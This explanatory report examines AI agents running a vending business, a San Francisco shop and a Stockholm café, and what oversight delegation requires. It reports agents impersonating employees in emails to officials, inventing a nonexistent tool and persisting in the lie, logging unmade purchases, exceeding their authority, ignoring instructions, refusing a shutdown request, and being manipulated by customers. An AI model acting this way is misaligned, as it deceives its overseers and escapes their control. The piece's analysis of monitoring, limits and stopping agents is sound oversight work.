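Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the instructions at overlapping times, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The case is strongest for the procedures and tools, because Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among its most effective changes and they address the most expensive errors. For example, an agent that can see it paid $60 for a cube is less likely to sell it for $50.

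Better models probably helped too, but a newer model was not enough on its own. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines at AI companies and similar firms, run by agents using six different models. None had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly intervened. One agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and offered another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The steady profits in Anthropic's chart began soon after the release of Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, but this is weak evidence that the model made a difference, because Anthropic kept changing other parts of the set-up.

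The chief executive seems to have contributed least, and Anthropic concludes that the business may have started to make money in spite of it. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Refunds and store credits give up all the revenue from a sale, while discounts give up only part of it. For example, a shop that gives 100 discounts of $1 and 10 refunds of $4 each month loses $140. If it cuts discounts to 20 but triples refunds to 30, it still loses $140.

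Seymour Cash, the supervising agent, ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. The two sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". In one progress report, Seymour Cash listed a revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. A supervising agent is useful only if it catches errors the first agent misses, and two copies of the same model will often miss the same errors.

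Some of the improvement came from changes outside the agents. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it easier to profit from metal cubes, and employees got tired of pressing for discounts. To separate the causes, Andon Labs could run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old ones. It could do this hundreds of times in Vending-Bench, its simulated vending business, though real customers are less predictable than simulated ones.

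### Customers who wanted to trick it

Even in the second phase, the agents were easy to mislead. An engineer suggested a contract that would fix the price of 400 pounds of onions for January. Both Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. Claudius also had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, Claudius accepted an employee's unsupported claims about the votes and announced that a man called Mihir had been elected chief executive, which the people overseeing the project had to reverse.

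Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The profits in Anthropic's offices are therefore a poor guide to what the same agent would earn from strangers, some of whom would come because it gives in to persistent requests.

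### A shop and a café open to the public

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles, games and other gifts. The shop is run by Luna, an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. Luna's only instructions were to stay within the budget and make a profit (*New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI*, SFist, 2026).

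Luna designed the brand, chose the products and found painters to decorate the shop. It also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, describes its businesses as having no human decision-makers. But people still approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise, and a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting adds that they obtained the permits and handle personnel matters. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in Luna's name, calls the people the agent asks for help "the Board".

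| | Luna | People at Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Chooses products, suppliers and prices | Signed the lease, approve significant purchases |
| Staff | Picks workers, sets shifts, can recommend a dismissal | Employ and pay the workers, decide on a dismissal |
| Running the shop | Sets opening hours and staff policies | Obtained the permits |
| Unusual problems | Asks for help | Answer as "the Board" |

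The lease was the largest commitment. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports a rent of $7,500 a month for three years. The total, $270,000, is nearly three times Luna's whole budget.

In August, newspapers reported that Luna had become the first AI to fire a human. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had given the worker warnings and extra training, but it had lost track of the attendance policy it wrote months earlier. Staff at Andon Labs told Luna to look up its own rules and assess whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and the staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026), Andon Labs says that Luna "needed a nudge". People started the review and made the final decision, so in this case Luna was closer to an adviser than a manager.

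Luna also made simpler mistakes, scheduling nobody for opening day and ordering too many kinds of scented candles. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, reports that Luna also made false statements about the shop and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

By late April, the shop had lost about $13,000. Luna calculated that it had to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent alone costs about $250 a day, and one worker for eight hours at, say, $20 an hour would cost another $160, so $500 would be enough only if that figure was earnings after paying for the stock. Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely (KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). The shop had not made a profit by August, so the founders were right. A journalist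 who visited in September found no customers.

In April, Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini. The café took in just over $5,700 in its first few weeks, and less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000 (Associated Press, *Meet Mona*, Daily Sabah, 2026). Much of the money had gone on setting up. In November, the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the AI model alone cost as much to run as the café took in, or more (Tuutti, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, 2026).

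Some of Mona's mistakes may have come from its limited memory. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, 6,000 napkins, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an Andon Labs employee suggests Mona reordered things because its earlier orders no longer fitted in its context window. A stock list that the agent has to check before ordering, like the one Claudius received, might prevent this.

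Other mistakes came from working around obstacles. tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI* ("AI runs a café in Stockholm") reports that Mona could not use BankID, Sweden's digital identity system, so it chose suppliers that did not require it. It signed a three-year electricity contract for this reason, without comparing prices. When it applied for an alcohol licence, it emailed officials in the names of Andon Labs employees, apparently because officials would take real people more seriously. It promised to stop after a warning, but soon used another colleague's name.

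Neither business had a human-run counterpart for comparison, so the losses do not show how much worse the agents were than human managers. Many new shops and cafés lose money, and a gift shop with a high rent might have struggled under any manager. The agents' errors are better evidence than the losses, because an ordinary manager would remember how many gloves she had ordered. Petersson says the agents do best in simple businesses. He doubts that people could run a vending machine much better than his agents do, but he finds shops and cafés messier because they involve contractors, baristas and city officials.

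### What delegation requires

A manager can check each recommendation from an algorithm before acting on it, but when she delegates to an agent, she has to decide beforehand what it may do and check afterwards what it did.

She first has to limit its spending. A person should approve an order if the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review, which is the case when

value of the order > cost of a review ÷ (chance that the order is wrong × share of wrong orders the reviewer catches).

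Suppose a wrong order wastes all the money spent on it and a review costs $4 of someone's time. If 2% of the agent's orders are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of those, reviews are worth their cost for orders above $4/(0.02 × 0.8), or $250. If the agent improves and only 1% of its orders are wrong, that threshold rises to $500. The agent also needs a limit on its total spending, because 50 orders of $240 in a day would cost $12,000 without triggering a review.

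Spending limits do not prevent every harmful action. The onion contract was worth only $260, but it was illegal, and an email in a colleague's name costs nothing to send. The manager therefore also has to limit the agent's authority, for example by requiring approval for any contract lasting more than a month, any job offer and any message to a public authority.

The software should enforce these limits wherever it can. Claudius could not overspend on suppliers because it had no way to pay them, but other agents gave discounts even after Andon Labs explicitly told them not to. More capable models do not remove this problem. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

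Managers can most safely delegate actions that are easy to reverse. If an agent sets a bad price for candles, the manager can change it the next morning, but she may be stuck with a bad electricity contract for three years. She can make some actions reversible by adding a delay before they take effect. After a customer pretended to have a budget of $1 million, one vending agent tried to email the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing its algorithms, but a person reviewed the message and stopped it. Delays matter most where results arrive slowly and the agent can act on a large scale, as Zillow's purchases showed.

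To check what the agent did, the manager needs records that the agent did not write. When a founder of Andon Labs asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it placed orders with Amazon, it described a tool that did not exist. It kept to the story when he challenged it and supplied technical details of the tool. In a trial with about 25 journalists at Fortune magazine, another agent recorded purchases it hadn't made, then ordered everything the night before it was needed. Bank statements, suppliers' invoices and copies of sent emails would reveal both kinds of error.

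Reading everything an agent writes soon takes too long. Andon Labs has other models read short, overlapping stretches of its agents' activity and report obvious problems immediately. These models often lack the context to tell whether a statement is true, so the company periodically has a more capable model search longer stretches. A manager could also have a person fully check a random sample of decisions, which would give her the error rate she needs for the approval threshold.

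The owner also has to be able to stop the agent without its cooperation, by blocking its card and cancelling its passwords. When one of the Fortune journalists told the agent to shut itself down and hand control to a person, it refused. That may have been the right response, because the journalist did not own the business, and the agent had also correctly rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. Someone also has to know which deliveries are due and who is working the next day, or stopping the agent will close the shop too.

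Finally, a named person has to answer for what the agent does. Emrah Karakaya of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm asked who would be to blame if a customer at the café got food poisoning (Sábado's *Café experimental sueco tem baristas humanos*, "Swedish experimental café has human baristas"). An agent cannot pay damages or appear in court. Andon Labs has partly addressed this by employing the workers itself, so their pay does not depend on Luna. The person responsible for an agent also needs enough time to review its work and the power to change its limits. Someone who supervises 40 agents between other tasks would be held responsible for their mistakes but could do little to prevent them.

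### What large organisations report

Some large organisations already let agents make important decisions. In December, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders whose organisations use agents. Agents make or approve material business decisions in 41% of these organisations, can start financial transactions in 21%, and can sign and execute contracts in 19%.

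In the previous year, 99% of the organisations had at least one problem or near miss with an agent that required someone to intervene or put it right. That figure includes errors that the organisation blocked before they had any effect. The survey did not measure severity, so a rejected order for too many napkins could count as much as a fraudulent payment.

Only 65% of respondents said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access, and 52% monitored most or all of their agents live. Just 6% said they could monitor agents, detect errors and recover from them across most or all of their agents.

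That 6% also reported better results. Among organisations whose agents had taken a wrong action, 77% of those with all three abilities had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the others. The 6% were also more likely to let agents carry out financial transactions without prior approval (54% against 33%) and to name saving time or money among the agents' most valuable results (64% against 39%).

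These figures are self-reported and show only correlations, as EY acknowledges, and EY sells advice on managing AI. Well-run organisations may have both better controls and better results, without one causing the other. Only about 105 of the organisations surveyed have all three abilities. An organisation that cannot detect its agents' errors also does not know how many it failed to stop, so the 62% may be too high and the real difference in stopped errors larger than the survey suggests.
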